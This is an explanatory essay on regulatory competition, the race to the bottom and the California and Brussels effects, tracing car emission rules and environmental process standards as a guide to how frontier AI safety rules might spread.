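# Regulatory Competition, the California Effect and the Spread of AI Safety Rules

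## What regulatory competition is and when it raises or lowers standards

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules to attract or keep firms, investment or tax revenue that could go elsewhere. A state might relax its pollution limits to win a factory, or a country might tighten its accounting rules to reassure foreign investors. Scholars have debated the effects for decades, mostly in company law, labour, banking and the environment. Many expect a race to the bottom, in which each jurisdiction loosens its standards because others have or might, until all have lower standards than they would jointly prefer. Others think competition gives people roughly the rules they want. Later work describes trading up, in which firms or governments adopt a stricter outside standard because they trade with the market that set it.

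A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though individual laws set their own thresholds. Many publish a safety framework, which describes how they test for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what they will do if they find them. There are only a few frontier developers, they sell across borders, and a model trained under one government's rules can do harm in another jurisdiction. The number of people a strict safety rule protects therefore depends a good deal on whether the rule spreads, stays local or drives developers away.

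### Choosing among governments

The modern theory of regulatory competition began with Tiebout (1956), *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, which considered how households choose where to live. It addressed a problem that the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had posed about public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. A government can't learn what people will pay for a public good the way a shopkeeper can, because a calculating voter understates how much he wants it and hopes that others will pay. Musgrave and Samuelson concluded that no market could determine how much of a public good to provide.

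Tiebout thought that voters could hide their preferences for public services from national governments, but much less easily from towns. If many towns offer different bundles of taxes and services, a family with children can move to one with good schools and a golfer to one with a municipal course. Moving reveals a preference that the voter would otherwise have hidden. Tiebout compared moving between towns to a shopping trip in the private market.

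His model needs seven assumptions. People move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from. They live on dividends, so they don't have to live near a job. No town's services help or harm its neighbours. Each town has a best size, at which its services cost least per head, because some resource in it is fixed. For example, a town whose 13,000 residents want 500 yards of beach cannot double its population if it has only 600 yards. Finally, towns below their best size look for newcomers, and towns above it try to reduce their population.

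In Tiebout's model, towns keep their own patterns of taxing and spending, people sort themselves among them, and the result is variety rather than a race to the top or bottom. Tiebout also saw that the model would break down where one town's policies have large effects on its neighbours. A town gains when its neighbour sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, for example, and suffers when its neighbour polices badly. He allowed that in such cases some functions might have to move to a higher level of government.

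### The race to the bottom as a game

Competition can turn out worse when two states compete for a factory's jobs and taxes than when towns compete for a household. Each pair of numbers in the table below gives the wellbeing of residents in State A and then State B, combining wages, tax revenue and clean air.

| | State B strict | State B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

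If B is strict, A gets 3 by staying strict and 4 by going lax, because factories move in from B. If B is lax, A gets 1 by staying strict, with clean air and no factories, and 2 by matching B. A does better by being lax whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore end up with 2 when both could have had 3, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire 1996) gives the traditional story of two states that start at the best level of strictness, seven on a ten-point scale, and compete each other down to four. There are as many factories as before, in different places, but the air is dirtier and wages and tax receipts are no higher. A common minimum standard solves the problem by removing the lax option, which is the usual argument for federal floors and international treaties.

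This result depends on the assumed payoffs. If the reward for undercutting a strict neighbour falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because few factories would move, a state facing a strict neighbour does better to stay strict. It is then stable for both states to be strict or for both to be lax, and the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to stay strict. If a state that is strict alone also gets 2.2 instead of 1, strictness becomes the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Competition then produces a race to the top, in which states gain by being stricter. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) cites work by the political scientist Beth Simmons on a real case in banking, where countries with lenient rules for bank capital and company accounts had reason to adopt stricter foreign rules because doing so attracted foreign money.

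Falling standards are not always harmful. Swire objected that the word "bottom" in "race to the bottom" combines two claims, that rules get laxer and that the result is bad. In the long debate over Delaware's corporate charters, both sides agreed that competition had loosened the law but disagreed about whether shareholders were worse off. Swire also described a race in the opposite direction, in which rules end up too strict because every locality refuses to host a facility whose total benefits exceed its total costs. Showing that a race to the bottom has occurred therefore requires evidence that standards fell and that the competing jurisdictions would have chosen higher ones if they had decided together.

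### The argument that competition is efficient

In 1988 Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, built a model in which states compete for capital and no race to the bottom follows. Each state chooses a tax rate on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. Capital goes where it earns most, and more of it raises local wages. Each state is too small to change what capital earns in the country as a whole. Under these conditions competition pushes the net tax on capital to zero, meaning that firms pay only for the public services they use, and each state tightens its environmental standard up to the point where

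*what residents would pay for a little more environmental quality = the wages they give up to get it.*

A laxer or stricter standard would make a state's residents worse off, because they would value the clean air or wages they gave up more than what they gained. Since all the gains and losses fall on the residents, the standard that suits them is also efficient for the country. States whose residents have different preferences choose different standards, much as Tiebout's towns do.

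The law professor Richard Revesz turned this into a challenge to US environmental law in 1992. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997), a reply to critics, set out the argument in four steps. First, states that compete for industry are selling the right to locate there, and competition among sellers is normally welcome. Second, the model by Oates and Schwab supports this view for environmental standards. Third, strategic behavior between states can lead to too much regulation as easily as too little, so it does not in general justify minimum standards. Fourth, if a federal minimum stops states from competing through lax pollution limits, they will compete by relaxing other rules or by offering tax breaks that leave public services short of money.

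This is a serious argument, but its claim of efficiency depends on the model, unlike its third and fourth steps. Oates himself described such models as restrictive in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (2001). Governments in them are small, do not react strategically to their neighbours, and have every tax they need. If a state can tax only mobile capital, raising the tax rate drives some of that capital away, which gives officials a reason to keep it with lax environmental rules. Swire added that officials must be able to measure a rule's costs and benefits, and must follow residents' preferences even when a well-organised industry disagrees. Most importantly, the harm must stay inside the state that permits it.

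When harm crosses the border, that last assumption fails and the efficiency result no longer holds. Take an invented plant that brings its home state $10 million in wages and does $15 million of damage, of which $5 million falls at home. Allowing the plant leaves the home state $5 million better off and the country $5 million worse off. Honest government and a full set of taxes don't fix this, because officials are serving only their own residents. Revesz called cross-border harm a "compelling" argument for federal rules wherever the states cannot bargain their way to a solution, but he insisted that it is a separate problem from the race to the bottom. Spillovers would lead to lax rules even if no factory could move.

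Oates distinguished three cases by where the harm falls. The quality of drinking water is mostly a local matter, so local governments can set the standard. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so it requires a common rule. Most pollution falls between the two. The severe risks that safety frameworks address are closer to carbon dioxide, because an engineered pathogen or a large cyberattack may hurt people far from where a company trained the model. Other assumptions also look doubtful for AI. Officials can hardly measure the expected damage from accidents that have not yet happened, and frontier AI is not a market of many small firms dealing with many small states. According to Revesz, standards can end up too lax when a firm has market power and too strict when a state does.

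### The firm's choice when one market is strict

In the models so far, firms respond to a strict rule by moving. Many firms instead stay where they are and decide how to sell into the strict market. They can comply everywhere, make a second version for that market, or leave it. Three quantities settle the choice:

- *M* is the profit the firm earns in the strict market before it pays for compliance.
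- *V* is the added cost of making and maintaining a separate, compliant version for that market alone.
- *W* is the added cost of meeting the strict rule worldwide, including any sales lost elsewhere because the product has become dearer or less capable.

The firm complies everywhere if *W* is the smallest of *W*, *V* and *M*. It makes a second version if *V* is the smallest, and leaves if *M* is the smallest.

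Suppose a developer earns $200 million in a strict market. Making a separate version of its model for that market would cost $50 million, while complying worldwide would add $30 million to its costs. The developer saves $20 million by complying everywhere, and its customers in other countries get a model that follows a rule their own governments never passed. Changing any one of these numbers can change the result.

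| *M* | *V* | *W* | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | $50m | $30m | Complies everywhere |
| $200m | $50m | $80m | Makes a second version |
| $200m | $10m | $30m | Makes a second version |
| $40m | $50m | $30m | Complies everywhere |
| $20m | $50m | $30m | Leaves the strict market |

In the second row, the rule has become expensive to follow worldwide, perhaps because it slows the product down and customers elsewhere object. In the third, engineers have found a cheap way to switch features on and off by country. In the fourth, the strict market is too small to cover the cost of a separate version, but the firm still applies the rule worldwide, because leaving the market would mean giving up $40 million to save $30 million. A firm can also stay out of a market temporarily, launching late there while it works out what the rule requires.

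These inequalities leave out the possibility that a firm stays and breaks the rules. If a violation carries a $500 million fine and has a one-in-twenty-five chance of being detected, it costs the firm $20 million on average, which is less than either form of compliance in the example.

### Eight conditions for a strict rule to spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, developed this reasoning into a theory of when one jurisdiction can set rules for others. She studied what she named the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, which happens either because firms follow them elsewhere (de facto) or because other legislatures copy them (de jure). Her theory extends the older idea of the California effect, which is trading up driven by a large, strict market. The political scientist David Vogel named that effect after California's car emission rules. The first five conditions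 below are Bradford's, and the other three come from the wider literature.

1. Market size: the strict market is worth more to the firm than the cost of complying.
2. Regulatory capacity: the government has the expertise, money and penalties to enforce its rule.
3. Strict rules: its rule is the most demanding one the firm faces.
4. Inelastic targets: the people or things that the rule governs cannot easily move out of reach.
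5. Non-divisibility: a separate version for each market costs more than meeting the strictest rule everywhere.
6. Firms that gain from uniform rules: some companies have a reason to lobby for the strict rule elsewhere.
7. Conduct that outsiders can check: the regulator can tell whether a firm has complied.
8. No higher authority able to cancel the rule.

Market size depends more on how much a firm sells in a market than on national income. Bradford's example is an EU directive on recycling cars and removing toxic metals from them. It had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but a considerable effect on Korean and Japanese ones. Regulatory capacity can lag behind market size, since a fast-growing economy may take years to build agencies that can exclude offenders from the market. Strictness matters because a firm that meets the toughest rule usually meets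 the laxer ones too. If two governments are strict on different points, a firm that cannot treat the two markets separately may end up meeting the stricter rule on each point, which is a higher standard than either government required.

Inelasticity explains why the same government can be powerful in one field and weak in another. European consumers stay in Europe, so a seller must either follow European product rules or give up those customers. Capital moves more easily. Bradford observes that a European tax on financial transactions could send trading to other financial centres, and that a shipping company can choose which flag its vessels fly. Similarly, an AI developer that moves its headquarters out of a state escapes duties that apply to companies based there, but must still meet duties that apply to companies selling there unless it gives up those sales.

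Non-divisibility corresponds to *W* < *V* in the inequalities, and Bradford found that its sources can be economic, legal or technical. Dow Chemical had economic reasons when it announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the goods. The legal source applied when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both companies were American and US authorities had cleared the deal, but it could not go ahead anywhere, because two firms cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google faced a technical obstacle when it had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. Bradford warned that technical obstacles can disappear as companies develop better ways to divide their products. Wages and working hours have always been divisible, so a multinational that follows European labour law in Europe need not follow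 it anywhere else.

Firms that gain from uniform rules matter most in turning corporate practice into foreign law. An exporter that has paid to meet a strict standard competes at home against firms that have not, so it has a reason to ask its own legislature for the same rule. But Almada (2025) points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that the same businesses may lobby against EU-style rules if they find them too cumbersome or can avoid them by making separate products.

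Swire and Bradford disagree about how far trading up extends beyond standards that outsiders can check. A product standard covers the features of what is sold, so California can test a car at the point of sale. A process standard covers how something is made or run. To enforce one against a factory in Nevada, California would need that state's permission to monitor the smokestack, and would then have to defend any import ban in court. Swire concluded that trading up works for a narrow set of environmental laws. Bradford replied that it also reaches privacy and competition law. Her cases do go well beyond physical goods, but in several of them the EU had direct power over the company, through merger approval or large fines. That power helps somewhat with conduct that isn't visible in the product, provided the regulator can find out about it.

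The last condition concerns federal preemption, in which federal law displaces US state law, and its equivalents elsewhere. Most federal environmental standards are minimums that states may exceed. Revesz noted that some standards for pesticides and vehicles are also maximums, and he thought this could be sensible for goods made at large scale, since differing state rules would break up the national market. But preemption, as Swire pointed out, also stops a state such as California from trying a stricter rule that others might later adopt. Some states have passed laws that bar their own environmental agencies from regulating emissions more tightly than federal statutes require. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped to spread these laws.

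The eight conditions play different roles. Bradford treats her five as necessary for a market to set global rules by itself, and regards two of them, market size and non-divisibility, as largely outside a government's control. Lobbying by firms affects whether other legislatures follow. If nobody can check whether firms comply, they may say they do when they don't. A higher authority can end the process at any point.

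### Other reasons why policies converge

Competition is only one possible reason two jurisdictions end up with the same rule. The second government may have learned from the first, having judged that its rule worked. It may have been coerced, because someone threatened sanctions or made the rule a condition of membership or aid. Or it may have imitated the first, copying a text because it was familiar or prestigious without looking closely at its results. Governments can also agree on a common rule by treaty, for any of these reasons.

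Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance describes how jurisdictions learn from one another. Independent jurisdictions face a common problem, do not know what works, watch one another's results and borrow selectively. They may converge in time, or keep different rules where their circumstances differ. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, drew on this theory and expected the EU's AI Act to influence other countries more through such learning than through the Brussels effect, partly because so many of its provisions are procedural and open-ended.

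In practice, US states adopt similar rules partly through imitation and partly through competition, with some fear of a higher authority. According to *The Race to the Middle*, an article in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, they often choose mainstream rules because companies ask for regimes they already know, because compatible rules are more useful to everyone, and because a state in the mainstream runs less risk of federal intervention. The Brussels effect is also hard to classify. Bradford puts it between cooperation and coercion because foreign firms would often prefer another rule, but adjust since giving up the European market would cost them more.

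Resemblance between two laws is therefore weak evidence of a Brussels effect. Almada reports that American lawyers saw European influence in Colorado's AI law and that a Brazilian bill took its framework from the EU, and he observes that people now use "Brussels effect" for every kind of EU influence on lawmaking. The order of events is better evidence, because in Bradford's account companies change their practice first and legislatures follow, often at the companies' request. If a legislature copies a foreign statute before any company has adjusted to it, learning or imitation is the more likely explanation.

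### How often races happen

In *Regulatory Races*, the broadest survey of the evidence, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and found few races of any kind. They reasoned that a race occurs only if firms migrate in response to differences in the costs and benefits of regulation, and governments shape their rules to influence that migration. They found that these two conditions rarely hold together. Much more often, politics inside each jurisdiction produces a patchwork of rules that resembles Tiebout's sorting. When rules do converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation than a race.

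Studies of US air pollution support the same conclusion. Oates notes that 82 local air pollution programmes were in place by 1956, before Congress imposed national standards in 1970, and that emissions of soot and dust had been falling since the late 1940s. He also reports that Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, who studied spending to control pollution between 1977 and 1994, found that strict neighbours increased a state's spending while lax neighbours had no visible effect.

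However, a newer study, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined how US states enforced federal rules on surface mining and air pollution over 35 years, and found that states reacted to one another in the lopsided way that race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. For mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. Both sets of findings can be right because they concern different things. A state can leave a standard on the books, and firms can go on spending to meet it, while inspectors visit less often and fine less, which a survey of statutes would miss.

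The review by Carruthers and Lamoreaux grew out of an exchange at a 2008 conference, which Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation*. Barney Frank, then a senior congressman working on financial reform, described how effectively businesses fought proposed rules by saying that the cost would force them to move. Lamoreaux asked whether he and his colleagues had any way of assessing such threats, and Frank answered that this was exactly where they needed scholars' help. The research that followed suggests that legislators should discount many of these threats. It does not rule out a race to the bottom in which no firm moves, because a government that believes a firm will leave may loosen its rule before the firm has to decide.

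## Car emission rules and the California effect

Car emission limits apply to all cars sold in a market, wherever they are built. ICCT (2017), a clean transport research organisation, points out that carmakers would not benefit from leaving a country that tightened its standards. When California set strict limits, carmakers had to decide how to supply the state rather than whether to move.

### From Los Angeles smog to national limits

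According to the consultancy MJB&A (2018), California issued the first tailpipe standards in the United States in 1966. They limited carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, the unburnt fuel that helps form smog. If every state had set its own limits, carmakers could have faced fifty different standards. Congress avoided this by reserving the power to set limits for the federal government, except in California, whose authority it preserved in the Air Quality Act of 1967.

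The Clean Air Act still has this structure, as *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*, by the lawyers Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues (2026), explains. Section 209 bars states from setting emission standards for motor vehicles, but California may ask the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver. Section 177 allows other states to adopt the standards for which California has a waiver, but not to write their own, so a carmaker faces at most two sets of limits in the country.

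Each time another state copies California's rule, a carmaker that ignores the rule would lose that state's buyers too. By April 2026, twelve other states had adopted California's latest car programme. *US Automakers on Edge Over California Emissions Suit*, in Mexico Business News, cites an S&P Global Mobility estimate that the group accounts for 29% of national new-vehicle sales, while Alston & Bird's *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026) gives an estimate of 40.7% of national new light-duty registrations.

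Federal limits soon followed California's. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) describes the state's smog rules as a model for the national effort that produced the EPA and the Clean Air Act around 1970. In 1970 Congress called for 90% cuts in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. American carmakers resisted, and Congress postponed the deadlines several times, eventually to 1980 and 1981.

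Carmakers met the limits largely with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns much of the pollution into less harmful gases. Leaded petrol ruins converters, so the new cars also needed unleaded petrol. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that cars today are 99% cleaner than in 1970, and that California's early use of its authority is a major reason converters are now standard.

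California sometimes asked for more than carmakers could deliver. In 1990 it required them to sell some zero-emission vehicles, but it later had to scale the rule back because carmakers could not build such cars at a reasonable price. A paper on regulation and innovation from the National Academies calls this a good example of overreach.

### How Europe caught up

European limits tightened later. In the 1980s Germany, where acid rain had alarmed the public, pressed the European Community, the EU's predecessor, for stricter standards. The geographers Perkins and Neumayer (2012) recount the episode from earlier studies in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*. German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that could meet its tougher limits. Moving European standards closer to American ones gave these carmakers an advantage over some of their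 European rivals, at least for a time, which made the German government considerably more willing to push for the change.

The plan for a single European market also helped. According to *Liberal Environmentalism*, a history of the European standards, policymakers needed common limits to create one internal car market, and carmakers wanted them so that they could have longer production runs and compete on equal terms. Euro 1, the first European standard that required converters on petrol cars, took effect in 1992, five years after the comparable American one. Four tighter versions had followed by 2009.

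### Vogel's explanation

David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) explained such cases by a combination of three factors. One is a strict market large enough to justify a redesign. Another is that companies that have already made the redesign can expect to gain from the same rule at home, because complying costs them less than it costs their competitors.

Suppose cleaner equipment adds $300 to the cost of each car an exporter builds, and would add $500 for a local rival that has yet to develop it. If the exporter voluntarily fits the equipment to its home-market cars, it has a $300 disadvantage against the rival's dirtier cars, but if the law requires both companies to fit it, the exporter has a $200 advantage. The exporter therefore has good reason to lobby for the stricter rule and little reason to exceed the existing one voluntarily.

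The last element of the California effect is an alliance between environmental groups and the exporters that already comply. Both ask the legislature for the same law, the groups because they want cleaner air and the exporters because they want an edge over their rivals. Perkins and Neumayer add that campaigners can use the exporters' cars as evidence that the technology is within reach. When a local factory already builds a cleaner model for foreign buyers, its competitors cannot easily persuade a government otherwise.

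The change in the law matters so much because cars are only partly non-divisible. Carmakers design a basic engine to meet the strictest limit among the countries where they plan to sell it, so buyers in laxer countries often get a cleaner engine than their law requires. But the most efficient converters are expensive, and companies commonly fit a different one for each country's rules. Cleaner engines may also need better fuel than local refineries make. Without a domestic law, buyers in laxer countries therefore get only part of the improvement.

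The effect also seems to have been much weaker outside the car industry. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, found "at best a minor role for California" in what other states spent on pollution control overall. California's immediate neighbours did not appear to use it as a guide. Because overall spending covers much more than cars, the result doesn't contradict Vogel's account of car emission rules, but it gives little support to the idea that states generally follow California.

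### Do exports and investment raise standards abroad?

Perkins and Neumayer tested Vogel's idea on up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country's standard for new petrol cars from 0, for no standard or one weaker than Euro 1, to 4, for the equivalent of Euro 4. They then measured how far each country's car industry depended on strict foreign markets:

*exposure = the sum, over all foreign markets, of (car and parts exports to that market × the strictness of its standard).*

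A country that sends $2 billion of cars and parts to a market at level 4 and $1 billion to a market at level 1 scores 9. If it sent all $3 billion to the level 1 market, it would score 3. The study also includes the stock of foreign investment in each country's car industry, because a multinational that builds cleaner cars elsewhere has the same reasons as an exporter to want a stricter local rule.

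They compared standards in 2008 with average exports and investment over the previous five years, allowing for income and the number of cars on the road. An increase of one standard deviation in export exposure, roughly the typical gap between a country and the average, was associated with 90.2% higher odds of a standard one level stricter. The same increase for foreign investment was associated with 44.7% higher odds. If a country had a 50% chance of having the stricter standard, these higher odds would raise that chance to about 66% and 59% respectively.

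The export result is more robust than the investment result. It held after controlling for general openness to trade and investment, whereas the investment result did not. It also held in a stricter test that used only changes within each country from 1993 to 2008 and removed shocks common to all countries. Investment had no significant effect in that test, but this is weak evidence against an effect because the investment data had many gaps, which were filled with zeros.

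Saikawa (2013) similarly found, using data from 129 countries over twenty years, that pressure from importing countries with strict standards had moved even poor countries toward rich countries' rules. Both studies are statistical, and neither can show who lobbied whom. Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge that a government might instead be following its main trading partner, or tightening its standards as industrial policy to make its carmakers more competitive. Their study also covers only product standards in one industry, and they think the case for a race to the bottom is stronger for process standards.

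### Drezner's rival account

The political scientist Daniel Drezner instead put governments at the centre of his theory, which he set out in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) and summarised in an essay, *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*. He saw a large domestic market as a form of state power, and argued that at the time only the United States and the EU had enough of it to write rules that others would follow. In his theory, global regulation is effective when the two agree, but when they disagree, each promotes its own standard and coordination remains incomplete.

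Whether the American and European governments agree depends on how much it would cost each to change its existing rules. Drezner found that this cost was low for the technical management of the internet, on which the two governments agreed, and high for genetically modified crops, on which they did not. Other countries then split between the American and European rules on crops. He expected agreement to be hardest in mature or immobile sectors, in which he included consumer products.

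Cars were not one of his four main cases, and they fit his theory only in part. The United States and the EU never adopted a common emission standard. They test cars over different driving cycles, and American limits have been tougher on nitrogen oxides, while recent European ones were tougher on carbon monoxide. Most developing countries, including China, based their rules on the European standards, while Chile and a few others mainly followed the American ones. This resembles the split over genetically modified crops. However, both the American and European standards grew much stricter over time and other countries tightened their rules too, which is easier to explain by trade than by agreement between the two powers.

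In Cato Unbound's *While "Great States" Sleep* (2007), the political scientist Jeremy Rabkin treated Vogel's book as strong support for Drezner's point that regulatory competition need not become a race to the bottom. Ann Florini, another respondent, objected that Drezner took governments' interests as given when companies often shape them. Germany in the 1980s illustrates her objection. Its government demanded the stricter European rule, as Drezner would expect, but pushed harder because German exporters stood to gain.

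As with the Brussels effect, the order of events would help to separate the two accounts. If Vogel is right, carmakers should move before legislatures, whereas if Drezner is right, the large powers should settle their positions first and other governments should follow whether or not they have car exporters. The best test would compare countries that depend equally on Europe for trade and aid but sell different numbers of cars there. Perkins and Neumayer partly address this, finding an effect of car exports even after controlling for general openness to trade and worldwide shocks. But a country that sells many cars to Europe is also easier for Europe to pressure, so their result favours Vogel without ruling out Drezner.

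### Congress withdraws the permission

California's power over American carmakers always depended on federal consent. In December 2024 the Biden administration granted waivers for three programmes, covering cars, electric trucks and nitrogen oxides from heavy vehicles. According to Fox Business' *Auto stocks mixed after Trump signs rollback of California EV mandate*, the car programme would have required 35% of new sales to be zero-emission in the 2026 model year. That share would have risen to 100% by 2035.

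The Trump administration used the Congressional Review Act to cancel the three waivers, rather than trying to revoke them through the EPA. It had revoked an earlier waiver through the EPA in its first term, but the Biden administration restored it in 2022. Under the act, Congress can cancel an agency's rule by simple majority, and the agency may not reissue a substantially similar one without a new law. The EPA had always classed waivers as orders, according to the California Attorney General's Office, but in February 2025 it relabelled the three as rules and sent them to Congress. The Senate's parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, both thought the act did not cover waivers. Congress voted to cancel them anyway in May, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June.

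California and ten other states sued. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* (2026) reports that at a hearing in February 2026 the judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" under an earlier appeals court ruling. That month the EPA repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and the 2009 finding that was their legal basis. In March the Justice Department sued to block California's older car programme, which the state had gone back to after losing the new one.

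The EPA then sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, including the one for that older programme and one from 2009, and sent another two in July. On 2 September a federal judge, Beryl Howell, ordered the agency to withdraw the June submissions. She wrote in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* that the manoeuvre could halt future efforts by both the agency and the states to control emissions. Her ruling may not help California recover the first three waivers. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, notes in Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers* that Congress has already acted on those, and judges may be more reluctant to overturn a decision of Congress than one of an agency.

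### What carmakers did next

The car industry welcomed the cancellation, although parts of it had once gained from strict limits. An S&P analyst called the cancellation "a sigh of relief" in Government Technology's *Auto Industry Responds to End of California's EV Rules*. Oil refiners had an even stronger motive to oppose California, because electric cars need no petrol, whereas catalytic converters only make petrol cars cleaner. The refiners' trade associations joined the EPA's side in Howell's court.

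Companies soon cut back their electric models. UC Davis' *The EV Cliff Arrived on Schedule, But Not Just Buyers Ran Away* counts about $53 billion in write-downs by the three Detroit carmakers. Ford ended its electric F-150 pickup, Stellantis cancelled an electric Ram, and General Motors delayed its large electric trucks indefinitely. The electric share of new car registrations in California fell from 21% in 2025 to 13.7% in the first quarter of 2026.

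Not all of this decline was due to the lost waiver. A $7,500 federal tax credit for buyers expired in September 2025, Congress reduced the fines for missing fuel-economy targets to zero, and tariffs raised the price of imported cars. The UC Davis researchers estimate from a survey that losing the credit would cut sales by at most about 20%. Since the electric share fell by 35%, they attribute roughly half the decline to carmakers offering fewer models. But that half is the part the survey estimate doesn't explain, and some of it could be due to buyers rushing to purchase before the credit ended. The study does not separate the waiver's effect from that of the other federal changes.

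Some carmakers have hedged by talking to California again, as CBT News' *California pushes ahead on EV mandates as Detroit automakers reengage regulators* describes, even though General Motors expects to save up to $750 million from looser federal emission rules. They have reason to be careful, because if California wins in court, they could face a state that demands electric cars while the federal government discourages them. The state hopes to have new standards ready by 2027 for model year 2031 cars, and its regulators have signalled that an all-electric market by 2035 may no longer be practical, according to Axios' *EV mandates fade as California, others plot new clean air strategy* (2025).

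California has also tried to replace legal force with agreements and money. In 2023 several truck makers signed a contract to meet the state's truck standards even if a court challenge to them succeeded. After Congress cancelled the waivers, four of the companies sued to escape the contract, and in October 2025 a judge partly suspended its enforcement. In July 2026 thirteen carmakers agreed to match $135 million of state money for rebates to first-time buyers of zero-emission vehicles (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom secures 13 automakers to offer instant rebates*, 2026). At $3,500 for each new car, the combined $270 million would cover about 77,000 vehicles. The rebate agreement does not require carmakers to sell electric cars in other states.

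### Which conditions decided the outcome

The effect outlasted California's waiver where other governments had already written the standard into their own law. Cancelling a waiver does not change the European limits or those of the countries that copied them. Inside the United States, the other states' electric-car quotas depended on California's waiver, so one vote in Congress removed the legal basis for all of them at once. Washington, Vermont and Oregon have since taken steps to stop enforcing parts of the programmes.

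The quota was also a different kind of rule from the old tailpipe limits, and would probably have spread less well even if its waiver had stayed in force.

| Condition | Tailpipe limits | Electric-car quota |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | California, then the states that copied it | The same group of states |
| Non-divisibility | Partial: shared engines, separate converters | Weak: companies can send electric cars to some states and petrol cars to others |
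| Firms that gain from uniform rules | Exporters that already complied | Makers of electric cars, against most of the older carmakers and the refiners |
| Conduct that outsiders can check | Yes, by testing a car | Yes, by counting sales |
| No higher authority able to cancel the rule | Federal government consented and later adopted limits of its own | Federal government withdrew consent |

Under a quota, carmakers can easily divide the market by selling a different mix of cars in different states. Even after the fall in early 2026, electric cars made up 13.7% of new registrations in California but 5.8% of new cars sold nationally. California had a large market and a rule that outsiders could check, but these were not enough to protect the quota once most of the industry wanted it gone and the federal government agreed. Federal attempts to override state AI laws pose the same danger to any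 state rule that companies have not yet built into their products everywhere.

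## Product rules and process rules, from pig farming to AI training

California's tailpipe limits are product standards, so an inspector in Los Angeles can check a Japanese car without visiting Japan. Many AI safety rules are process standards. They cover how a developer tests a model, protects it from theft and uses it inside the company, and customers learn little about any of this by using the finished model. Evidence from pollution, labour rights and pig farming only partly supports researchers' long-standing expectation that process standards would spread poorly through trade.

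### Why process standards should be harder to raise

Suppose a country makes its steel mills install filters, which add $30 to the cost of a $600 tonne of steel. Foreign mills without filters can then undercut them by $30 a tonne with identical steel. Customs officers cannot tell by examining the steel whether the mill had filters, so they cannot apply the rule at the border. If the rule instead limited toxic metals in the steel, every mill selling there would have to meet it.

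The political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Katharina Holzinger were among those who turned this difference into a general prediction. *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, by Holzinger and Sommerer, summarises it. Manufacturers in both strict and lax countries want a single product standard, because differing national rules split the market. That standard will probably be high if strict countries may keep out goods that fail their standards, and low if they must accept whatever other countries allow. A process standard doesn't split the market, since any customer can use steel from any mill, so mills in lax countries have little reason to want a common rule. Holzinger and Christoph Knill described the pressure that remains: as goods and capital move more freely, governments rewrite rules that put their own industries at a disadvantage. Many scholars therefore expected process standards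 to converge on the lowest common denominator.

Trade law adds to the difficulty. As Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) explain in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, the World Trade Organization generally does not let countries discriminate against imports because of how they were made. A government may bar goods made by prisoners but has no similar right to bar goods from factories that suppress unions.

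The prediction also assumes that process rules cost enough to matter. David Vogel doubted this for environmental rules. He thought that in all but a handful of industries, complying had cost too little to make rich countries choose between clean air and competitive firms.

### Pollution limits rose anyway

Holzinger and Thomas Sommerer tested the prediction on 17 environmental limits in 24 countries, most of them European, between 1970 and 2005. They counted every time a government tightened or loosened a limit, and treated a country's first limit as a tightening.

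| Kind of limit | Changes | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six product standards, such as lead in petrol | 569 | 550 | 19 |
| Eight process standards, such as sulphur dioxide from power plants | 253 | 229 | 24 |
| Three limits with no bearing on trade, such as recycling targets | 96 | 86 | 10 |

Process standards moved upward in 91% of cases, against 97% for product standards. Most of the few declines were not part of a race to the bottom. Sixteen of the 19 declines in product standards came from a new way of measuring car exhaust. Most of the declines in process standards came from Mexico and eastern Europe, where governments replaced very strict limits that they had never enforced with more realistic ones. The count includes such unenforced limits because it covers laws, not actual pollution.

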